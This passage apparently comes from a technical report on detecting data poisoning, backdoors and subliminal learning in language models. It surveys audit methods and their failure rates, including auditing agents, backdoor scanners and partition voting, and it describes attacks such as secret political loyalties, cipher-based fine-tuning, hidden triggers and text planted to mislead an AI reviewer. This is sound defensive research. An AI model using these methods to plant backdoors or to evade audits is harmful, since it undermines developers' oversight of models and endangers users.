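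Earlier tests on poisoned data were discouraging. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reported that standard influence functions failed to identify poisoned items accurately in deep networks. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they worked well when a dataset contained one trigger, but became much less accurate as the number of triggers grew. A simpler method, which looked for training items whose representations resembled that of the bad example, remained more accurate.

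Computing time is another obstacle. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to trace influence through 1,000 examples, not counting the preparation of H. At that rate, a million examples would take 13 days. A shortcut that only measures how closely each item matches the concept vector took 57 seconds for the same 1,000 examples, or about 16 hours for a million. The shortcut worked well when the training items resembled the bad behaviour, but sometimes failed completely when they didn't, as when wrong answers to school mathematics problems made a model malicious.

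Tracing a bad output back to the training inputs is most useful after an incident, when the auditor has an output to start from and a training log that narrows the search. It can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered, because there is no bad output to trace.

### Language models as readers

A language model can read far more data than people can, and unlike a list of rules, it can respond to meaning. The auditor tells the model what would be suspicious, gives it one item at a time, and asks for a rating with a reason. People then read the items with the highest ratings.

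In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested such a reader on poisoned training data with a political aim. They trained models to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician, and to behave normally with everyone else. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions. They then drew 100 random transcripts from each mix and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

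| Poisoned share of the mix | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These counts are too small to show that accuracy falls as the poison becomes rarer, though the apparent fall is what one would expect. For one correct flag out of three, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 79 percent. For five out of seven, it runs from about 36 to 92 percent.

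Lamerton and Roger measured how many of the top-rated transcripts were poisoned, but not how many of the poisoned transcripts the reader found. A random sample of 100 from the first mix would contain about 12 poisoned transcripts, so finding 5 suggests the reader gave most of them a lower rating. The reader also gave two harmless transcripts the top rating in every sample. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged transcript is enough to start an investigation. But if clean data also produces two flags per hundred, a flag by itself is little reason to suspect an attack.

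Still, an inexpensive reader of the training data did encouragingly well in one respect, finding some of the poison without being told the politician's name. When auditors questioned the trained models without knowing the name, the standard techniques never revealed the loyalty. But the poison was fairly blatant, since it encouraged political violence, and Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler attacks might evade such a reader entirely.

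An attacker can also add text to mislead the reader, such as a claim that the dataset is an approved safety test. The auditor should clearly present each item to the reader as material to examine, and should test the reader on some items that contain misleading instructions.

### Agents that also question the model

An AI agent can read part of the training data, form a theory about what a model would learn from it, and test the theory on the trained model. For example, if some of the data is written in a secret code, the agent can work out the code and use it to send the model a harmful request. Egler and colleagues built such an agent for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. It examines each fine-tuning job before the customer can use the resulting model.

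They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless jobs. In two attacks, a particular instruction made the model stop refusing harmful requests. Two hid harmful requests and answers in ciphers. Two trained the model on insecure code, one of them using a trigger. Another mixed 1 percent hostile data into ordinary examples, and the last used number sequences written by a badly behaved model. The harmless jobs covered general instructions, helpful conversations, proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching.

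The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. For each job it gave a risk score from 0 to 10, and Egler and colleagues counted scores above a threshold as detections. They gave it different combinations of these tools:

- **Dataset:** look at training items one at a time.
- **Summaries:** have another model read the whole dataset in sections and report anything suspicious.
- **Questions:** put the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning, and compare the answers.
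- **Standard test:** send the model 330 harmful requests and count how many it answers.
- **Adapted test:** send the same requests after changing them to fit the suspected attack, for example by adding a trigger.
- **Python:** write and run programs, mainly to encode requests and decode answers.

They audited every job 20 times with each combination, so each row below covers 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs.

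| Tools | Detected with no false positives | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Dataset, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
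| Dataset, questions, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, questions, adapted test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, with Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Access to the dataset helped the agent more than any other single tool, and questioning the models without it was almost useless. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the agent detected 23.1 percent of attacks with the dataset alone and 56.2 percent with a combination of tools that included Python. With that combination, it caught every kind of attack at least once, though the number sequences were the hardest to detect.

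More tools did not always improve detection. Giving the agent summaries as well as the dataset, questions and adapted test cut detection from 47.7 to 4.2 percent at the 1 percent false-positive rate, though not at the 5 percent rate. The agent could still recognize attacks, but it gave a few harmless jobs very high scores, so the threshold had to be set above most of the scores for real attacks.

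These figures are fragile. With 100 harmless audits, a false positive rate of 1 percent means one false alarm. In the last row, raising the threshold from 9 to 10 would have avoided that false alarm but cut detection from 56.2 to 6.2 percent. The true false positive rate could easily be several times higher than 1 percent. The audits also covered only five harmless jobs, and a company's real customers would be much more varied.

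Some false alarms had a reasonable basis. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and an agent that finds this has found a real fault, but not evidence of an attack. A capable enough agent may also persuade an ordinary model to misbehave.

In another experiment, combining audits reduced the errors. Ten agents with the dataset and questions each audited the same job, and an eleventh read their reports and investigated further. Together they detected 49.4 percent of attacks with no false positives, while one agent with the same tools detected 5.6 percent. One such audit cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so running ten or more audits is affordable for many jobs.

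The best current models are much more capable than Claude Sonnet 4 and would probably detect more of these attacks. Their false positive rate may not improve, however, because a better investigator also finds more weaknesses in harmless models. A company should measure both rates again whenever it changes the agent. Egler and colleagues found clear differences even between models of the same period. Given the dataset and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false positive rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3 percent.

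Sometimes the auditor can't see the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that instead compares the next-word probabilities of a fine-tuned model with those of the original. The auditor lists tasks the attacker might have targeted and looks for the one that was poisoned. The method assumes that the list includes the poisoned task, which is a large assumption if the auditor doesn't know what the attacker wants.

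### What a flag is worth

Most fine-tuning jobs are harmless, so even a low false positive rate can make most flags false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100,000 jobs and 1 in 1,000 is hostile. With a detection rate of 56.2 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the agent flags about 56 of the 100 hostile jobs and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 5 percent of the flagged jobs are hostile, and about 44 hostile jobs get through.

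In general, if p is the share of jobs that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flagged jobs that are hostile = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With the dataset alone, where d is 23.1 percent, the chance that a flagged job is hostile falls to about 2 percent. With the full set of tools, it would rise to about 75 percent if 1 job in 20 were hostile, as might be true of new accounts paid for with stolen cards. The same flag therefore deserves a quicker response when there is already other reason to suspect the customer.

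A company that automatically banned every flagged customer would ban about 18 innocent ones for each attacker. It is better to hold each flagged job for a second review. Suppose that review confirms 90 percent of the hostile jobs and clears 95 percent of the harmless ones. About 51 hostile and 50 harmless jobs remain, so about half the remaining flags are correct. This assumes that the second review makes different mistakes from the first. If both reviewers find Kashmiri suspicious, the second adds nothing. The second reviewer should use different evidence, such as the customer's history, or ask the customer what the data is for.

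The threshold should depend on how many extra reviews it takes to catch each additional attack and how much harm one attack could do. With all the tools in the last row of the table, accepting 5 percent false positives instead of 1 percent would catch about 4 more of the 100 hostile jobs but add about 4,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,000 extra reviews for each additional attack caught. With the dataset alone, the same change would catch 20 more, at 200 reviews each. The company should set the threshold before it sees the results, or someone will be tempted to raise it when an important customer's job scores just above it.

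A very low false positive rate is also hard to prove. If 100 harmless audits produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, an auditor needs about 3,000 harmless audits with no false alarms. The same arithmetic gives the size of a sample of training items.

### Planting known bad items

Published detection rates come from tests on other people's data and attacks. A company can test its whole audit with the same planted items it uses to measure how well one reader recognises hostile data.

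1. Someone outside the audit team writes the test items. They should cover several kinds of attack, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous, such as a trigger that makes the model name a fictional town.
2. That person inserts them into a copy of the dataset, stores the list where the auditors can't see it, and gives its hash to a third party.
3. The auditors examine the copy in the usual way and with the usual time limit. Some copies should contain no planted items, so that the auditors can't assume there is something to find.
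4. The company compares the flags with the list and calculates the detection rate for each kind of attack separately.
5. Before training, the company checks the hash of the real dataset to make sure that it has not used the test copy by mistake.

Planting more items gives a more precise estimate of an auditor's detection rate. If an auditor finds 12 out of 20, the detection rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 percent. Finding 120 out of 200 narrows the interval to about 53 to 67 percent. Estimating the false positive rate requires a separate set of unusual but harmless items, such as text in rare languages, medical slang or lessons on computer security.

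The planted items must not have incidental features that make them easy to spot. If they all have the same file date, come from one account or lack the spelling mistakes found elsewhere, the auditors may find them for reasons that would not apply to a real attack. The same problem arises when researchers plant faults in whole models. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditors, needed an extra stage of training because many of the models revealed these behaviours when asked, which would have made even a weak auditor seem to do well.

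Planted items cover only the attacks their writer thought of, so the writer should change them each time and try to get them past the current audit, preferably after seeing how it works. Some of them also have to be planted in groups, because an attack that spreads its effect over hundreds of innocent-looking examples has no single bad item for the auditor to find.

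## What inspecting the inputs misses and what to add

Innocent-looking items can corrupt a model because training adds their effects together. An influence too weak to notice in one item can determine the result if thousands of items share it.

### Harmless items that do harm together

Suppose a clean source of random digits produces a 7 in 10 percent of cases, and a manipulated source in 11 percent. A 7 is only 1.1 times as likely from the manipulated source as from the clean one, so a single 7 is almost no evidence of manipulation. Rejecting every 7 would remove 11 percent of the manipulated data and 10 percent of the clean data. But in 10,000 digits, the clean source will usually produce between 940 and 1,060 sevens, and the manipulated one about 1,100. An auditor who thinks to count sevens and knows how many to expect can therefore see the difference in the whole set.

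Selection alone can also make ordinary data harmful. Developers often train chatbots on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started with a public collection of 740,000 such pairs. They used an existing method to select 25,000 that would together encourage flattery and another 25,000 that would encourage malice. The selected pairs looked unrelated to either trait, but models trained on each set showed more of its target trait than models trained on a random selection.

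Nobody wrote or altered any of these pairs for the harmful selection. An auditor who judges items one at a time must give a pair the same verdict there as in the ordinary collection, so they will either reject harmless data or accept harmful data, however carefully they read.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The main example of this problem is *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in July 2025. Developers often train one model, the *student*, on the output of another, the *teacher*, as an inexpensive way to copy an ability. Cloud and colleagues found that the student can also pick up traits of the teacher that seem unrelated to the output.

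In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download.

1. They instructed the teacher to favour a particular animal.
2. They had it continue 30,000 short lists of random numbers between 0 and 999.
3. They discarded any answer that was not a properly formatted list of numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
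4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the instruction.
5. They asked this student for its favourite animal, and compared its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

Students named some animals, such as pandas and eagles, more often than the control did. The effect was larger for politicians. When the teacher was told to favour Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control.

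The results were uneven. Qwen students became less likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers after training on data from teachers that favoured those animals. Lists of chess moves had a weaker effect than numbers, and Ministral 8B hardly changed.

Reading the lists one by one would not have exposed the bias. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's lists from the control's. Given one list of each kind, it would pick out the biased one about 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Faults were easier to find in the trained model, as Qwen students gave a proper answer to the question about animals only about half the time, compared with 99 percent for the control.

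### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the case where teacher and student start with the same parameters, θ. Suppose a small change d gives the teacher its trait, so its parameters become θ + d. For a given input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes.

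The student starts at θ and trains to copy the teacher's outputs, so the gap it has to close is Jd. If training minimises the squared gap, one small step changes the student's parameters by

s = η JᵀJd

where η is the step size, as before. Multiplying s by d shows how far the step goes in the teacher's direction:

s · d = η (Jd) · (Jd) = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. Removing every mention of the trait from the data therefore doesn't remove the effect. If the student starts from different parameters, its table is different, the result is no longer a square, and the step can move the student in either direction.

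This proof covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the explanation over a whole training run, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. After the teacher learned the digits, the student learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It could then recognise 55 percent of digits on average, compared with 10 percent by guessing.

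The student's training steps pointed only slightly towards learning digits. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction, the average was 0.0075. But the value was positive in 78 percent of steps, and the small gains added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent. They needed labelled digits to calculate the component, and an auditor looking for an unknown trait has no such examples. A method that merely kept the student close to its original behaviour early in training left accuracy at 49 percent.

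Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different parameters, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) presents a shared start as a requirement. More recent results suggest that starting from different parameters reduces transfer rather than preventing it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo trained thousands of students on number lists and counted how many favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

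| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

These were small models, most with 160 million parameters, and the traits were harmless. When the training data is lists of numbers, choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student's looks like a useful precaution. It is much less useful when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way to copy a model. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found that traits transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues reported a form of subliminal learning that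 crossed model families and persisted despite 11 defences applied to the data.

### Auditing the dataset as a whole

An auditor can also treat the whole dataset as evidence about where it came from. The simplest approach is to count how often each item appears. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions. In one family of models, these lists still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the effect, so much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. In another family, they passed on only 5 to 36 percent, and counts alone would miss most of the signal.

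Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that would make an ordinary model most likely to produce the dataset. Their program first adjusts a set of numbers, used in place of a written instruction, until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. It then prompts the model to put the learned instruction into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the dataset.

The method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls. A closely related method identified it in 17, and seven other search methods never did. The method also worked on datasets that had not changed the student, so an unaffected student does not prove that the data is clean. It usually found an instruction describing flattery or malice in at least one of three attempts on the selected preference pairs, but almost never did on randomly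 selected pairs.

This is strong evidence that such signals are not invisible, but the researchers had built every dataset to contain one. In a large, mixed dataset, a single recovered instruction may capture only the strongest effect. It can also contain invented details. For example, one instruction to flatter people included a digression about carbohydrates. An auditor should test any instruction the method recovers on a trained model.

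### Backdoors that no practical test can find

The methods above could all fail against a dishonest trainer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can work out how to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

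The researchers prove two results, both assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

- **Against queries:** The firm can add a backdoor to any classifier by building in a check for a digital signature. Someone who can only send inputs will be unable to find even one on which the altered classifier and the original differ.
- **Against full inspection:** For two specific training methods, the firm can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and training data. One is called random Fourier features, and the other trains a simple network with a single hidden layer.

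In the second result, the firm uses genuine data and the agreed training method. It alters only the random numbers that training starts from, so inspecting the data doesn't reveal the tampering.

Both results are about a malicious trainer and a finished classifier, so they don't show that every poisoned dataset is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable with tests such as spectral signatures. They also leave open whether the result against full inspection extends to other popular training methods.

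The natural remedy is to have the client supply the random numbers, or have several parties generate them together, so that the trainer can't choose them. The verification procedure described earlier also leaves a dishonest trainer little to choose, because a hash of the data determines the starting parameters. Further training on clean data is less dependable, because the signature-based backdoor can be built to survive it.

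Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only supply labelled examples cannot protect a backdoor cryptographically. If the attacker's examples are enough to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

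The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that don't, and obtaining these may be the hardest part. It also excludes attackers who design the training inputs around a secret, so it doesn't cover every form of poisoning.

### Scanning the finished model

Testing the trained model can reveal an effect that isn't visible in any single training item, but tests of the model alone can miss narrow hidden behaviour. A backdoor scanner tries to find the trigger without knowing what the trigger does. Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, does this in three steps.

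1. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of text that it memorised in training. Backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.
2. It picks out suspicious phrases from these fragments.
3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and ranks the phrases by their effect. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output much more predictable.

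The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor too. It also requires no further training. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and described it as effective, with a low false positive rate. The announcement gives no figures for either claim, and a buyer would need them to estimate how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor.

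The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send queries can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A trigger that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways is harder to reconstruct, and Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor. The tests covered only language models.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that the first step would probably miss. The trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter, with no fixed phrase. When the researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment tested the idea that backdoored models reveal their poisoned data, not Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that a clean scan is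 weak evidence against triggers based on meaning or style.

Other tools also work well only in narrow cases. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports almost perfect detection of hidden traits carried by the part of a model that chooses individual words. Conditional behaviour stored deeper in the network remained a risk, and the researchers recommend relying on provenance to address it.

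### Comparing it with a model trained on trusted data

A developer can make some faults easier to see by training a reference model on trusted data and comparing the two models. In the subliminal learning experiments, comparison with control students made the effect obvious, but only because the researchers knew what to test for.

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) tested how well auditors do with less information. One team trained pairs of image classifiers. In each pair, one model was clean and the other was poisoned to label any image with a small red triangle as a truck. The two models' accuracy on ordinary images differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average. A second team had to identify the poisoned model.

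The best method changed each image slightly in the way most likely to cause an error, then compared how badly the two classifiers performed. It identified the poisoned classifier 82 percent of the time, and 100 percent of the time after a hint led the team to focus on trucks. Adding random noise to the images worked 58 percent of the time and another method worked 43 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even the best method could not reconstruct the trigger.

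Language models were harder to audit. One had learned to promise cures for incurable diseases. After a hint, the auditors noticed that its stories about cancer patients tended to end happily, but they still couldn't work out what was wrong with it.

A real auditor has a harder task because they don't know that one of the models is poisoned. Two models also differ for innocent reasons, including useful things one of them learned from the new data. The developer should therefore train both from the same starting model, with the same settings and about the same amount of data. Training two or three reference models with different random seeds shows how much variation to expect by chance. This is practical for most fine-tuning, but a trusted dataset large enough for the first stage of training a large language model rarely exists.

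Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, compare several models to find a trait that nobody has named. They take datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks, fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each, and record how the parameters change. The skills needed vary from task to task, but the teacher's trait should have much the same effect every time. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

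u ∝ S⁻¹m

where m is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary. In the simplest case, this divides the average in each direction by its variance. If a coding skill has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, it scores 0.2. A trait with an average of only 1 but a variance of 0.01 scores 100.

The auditor then exaggerates the change in this direction and reads what the model writes. In tests on animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal in answers about other things. The calculation always produces some direction, even when there is no trait, so the result is only a lead to investigate. The method also needs several datasets from the same teacher.

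### Keeping the data for later

A developer who has kept all the training data may be able to use it to reconstruct a backdoor after an incident. The incident may provide only a few examples of a trigger, but searching the stored data for similar items could find the larger number that Kaneko's method requires.

The developer should also keep rejected items and a record of how the rest were selected, so that an auditor can compare a set like Hu and colleagues' 25,000 preference pairs with the collection it came from. If someone discovers years later that a teacher was biased, the provenance records will show which models trained on its output.

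The 260 billion tokens of text used to train a 13-billion-parameter model fit on one ordinary disk, since at about four characters per token they come to roughly a terabyte. Images and video need far more space. Privacy law or a supplier's contract may require the developer to delete some items. Keeping the deleted items' hashes and sources, where that is allowed, would still show which models had used them.

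### Voting instead of detecting

Some defences work even if nobody finds the hostile items. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a user can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a method for classifiers that doesn't depend on such a structure.

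1. Use a hash of each item to assign it to one of k separate parts. The assignment depends only on the item itself, so adding other items never moves it.
2. Train one model on each part. Fix the order of the data and the random numbers, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all the models and return the answer with the most votes.

An inserted item lands in one part, so it can affect only one model and change at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10. Each vote that the attacker moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead of 30 by two, so 15 inserted items can at best produce a tie at 25. If ties go to the original answer, 15 items can't change the result. If ties go the other way, the guarantee covers 14. In general, the number of insertions or removals that the vote can withstand is

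(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 if it would lose. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes one item and inserts another. The guarantee holds whatever the hostile items contain. It also covers backdoors, as long as models trained on clean data would answer correctly when the trigger is present.

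Training each model on a small share of the data reduces accuracy. Levine and Feizi measured how many insertions or removals they could guarantee against while still classifying at least half the test images correctly.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
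| Small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

More parts allow a bigger lead, but on the harder tasks the models became so inaccurate that their predictions no longer agreed. The method does much better when the attacker can change labels but not images, because all the models can then learn general features from every image and only the labels need to be divided. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89 percent of the photographs correctly and withstood 392 changed labels.

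Training does not have to take longer. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used smaller models for the smaller parts of the data. Training 16 of them on 1.28 million images took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. However, processing 50,000 images with the trained models took 119 seconds instead of 15. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, no defense can improve on voting by more than a constant factor, provided that the models use their data as efficiently as possible.

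The method is hard to apply to large language models, which need far more data than one part would contain. Even if every model agreed, a vote would need about 500 models to withstand the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. Dividing their largest model's 260 billion training tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million for each. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

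Fine-tuning many copies of one large model would avoid this problem, but the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data. If the original model contained a backdoor, every copy would inherit it, and they could all vote for the same wrong answer. The same could happen if one biased teacher wrote the data for every part.

Voting is also hard to apply to text because fifty models can give the same answer in fifty different sentences, leaving no majority. They could vote on each word, but then all of them would have to run for every word. An attacker would need to change only the closest vote in a long answer, and everything after that word could change too. Egan and colleagues describe a related technique, *consensus decoding*, which can keep a trait out of the output when only a minority of several datasets carry it, but it doesn't stop a model trained on one of those datasets from learning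 the trait.

Voting is better suited to small classifiers with few possible answers, such as spam filters or programs that screen documents before they enter a training set.

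## Admitting data from the field in checked batches

In gated learning, the operator trains a separate *candidate* model on each checked batch of field data and releases the model only if it passes a series of tests. An attacker can still send hostile data, but the data has to get through every check, and the operator can undo the update.

### The procedure

| Step | What the operator must choose | Sign that it is going wrong |
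|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect | Which signals to record, and what to record about each sender | Items arrive without a sender or a date |
| 2. Hold | How long the batch waits | Staff regularly release batches early |
| 3. Limit each sender | The most one person can contribute, in total and on one topic | Many accounts stop just below the limit |
| 4. Audit | Which checks to run, and how many false alarms to accept | Flags rise sharply, or stop altogether |
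| 5. Train a candidate | Which saved model to start from, and how much old data to mix in | The parameters move much further than in past updates |
| 6. Test | Which results can block a release | Scores slip slightly with every update, or testers dislike a model that scores well |
| 7. Release to a few users | Who gets the candidate, and for how long | One group of users complains far more than the rest |
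| 8. Watch | Which figures to follow, and who can stop the release | Users correct or override the system more often |
| 9. Widen or roll back | What result triggers a rollback | Nobody knows which saved version is clean |

Holding a batch before using it gives the operator time to learn more about its senders. If someone steals an account on Monday and its owner reports the theft on Thursday, an operator who holds the batch for a week can still leave out what the thief sent. The operator should hash the batch when it closes, so that nobody can add to it during the wait without being detected. How often to update depends mainly on how much harm the delay does.

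A limit on each sender works only if accounts are hard to get. Suppose a batch contains 100,000 ratings and each account may contribute 20. A person with one account can supply at most 0.02 percent of the batch, but a person with 500 accounts can supply 10 percent. The operator can apply a single combined limit to all accounts that share a payment card or device. Each topic needs its own limit too, because 20 ratings are negligible among 100,000 but could outweigh all the other ratings of a small firm.

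Training the candidate from the released model takes the least compute, but any fault in that model carries over. Starting from an older, trusted checkpoint and retraining on every batch approved since then takes more compute, but lets the operator leave out a batch that has come under suspicion. The NCSC suggests that a person review an update before it goes further if its recorded parameters differ by more than a set amount from those of the original model or the previous update.

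The test data must come from a source that field users cannot write to, such as mail from accounts the provider runs itself. The operator should compare each candidate update with a fixed older version as well as with the current one. Suppose the operator compares updates only with the current version and rejects any that lower accuracy by more than half a percentage point. An attacker could lower accuracy by 0.2 points a week without any update being rejected, and after 25 weeks the system would have lost 5 points. A comparison with the version from before the attack would have stopped this in the third week, when the total loss reached 0.6 points.

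The rarer a fault is, the larger the trial release has to be. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, about 3,000 conversations give a 95 percent chance that it appears at least once. Somebody also has to report it, and if only one affected user in 100 does, the trial needs about 300,000 conversations. At the same reporting rate, a fault that appears once in a million conversations needs 300 million, which is too many for a trial. An attacker with a backdoor can also leave the trigger unused until the model reaches everyone.

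After a rollback, the operator should also discard or re-examine the data that arrived while the faulty model was in use. Users were reacting to its answers, so their ratings and corrections may reflect the fault and introduce it into the next batch. Where the data never leave users' devices, nobody can read a batch, so the operator has to rely more on the limits and the tests.

### Testing a message by training with and without it

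Spam filters show why new training data needs to be checked and why the check is hard to design. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for example every week, on all the mail it receives. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its header. Every attack message was correctly labelled as spam when the filter trained on it.

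SpamBayes gives each word w a score:

score(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words to classify the message as legitimate, spam or unsure.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and "invoice" appears in 50 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam ones. The word's spam score is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word. It now appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.68. If each attack message contains a whole dictionary, the scores of almost all words rise in the same way.

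Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on a public collection of real email. Their most effective practical version used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. When attack messages made up 1 percent of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate email. A version using an English dictionary of 98,568 words did less harm because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings.

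The 1 percent figure understates the size of the attack. When attack messages made up 2 percent of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on each sender's share of words, rather than messages, would have blocked this version of the attack.

Another version of the attack targeted a single future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam full of words likely to appear in the bid. With 300 attack messages and an original training set of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30 percent of the words changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the 20 target messages.

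Nelson and colleagues then tested a defence that they called Reject On Negative Impact. It measures the harm a message does by training with and without it:

1. Draw 20 messages for training and 50 for testing from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the message under examination.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
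4. Repeat this for five random draws and average the results.
5. Reject the message if the average harm exceeds a limit.

The training set is tiny, so one message can make a visible difference. In a set of 10,000 messages, most single messages would have an effect too small to measure.

The test caught every dictionary message and raised no false alarms. Each dictionary message made the filter misclassify an average of at least 6.8 legitimate messages that it had previously classified correctly, while the most harmful of 120 ordinary spam messages caused an average of 4.4 such errors. Any limit between those two numbers separates the dictionary messages from the ordinary spam perfectly. But the trial was small, and the researchers called it preliminary. Even with no false alarms in 120 attempts, the true false positive rate could be about 2.5 percent. All 120 messages were spam, so the trial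 didn't measure how often the test would reject unusual legitimate mail.

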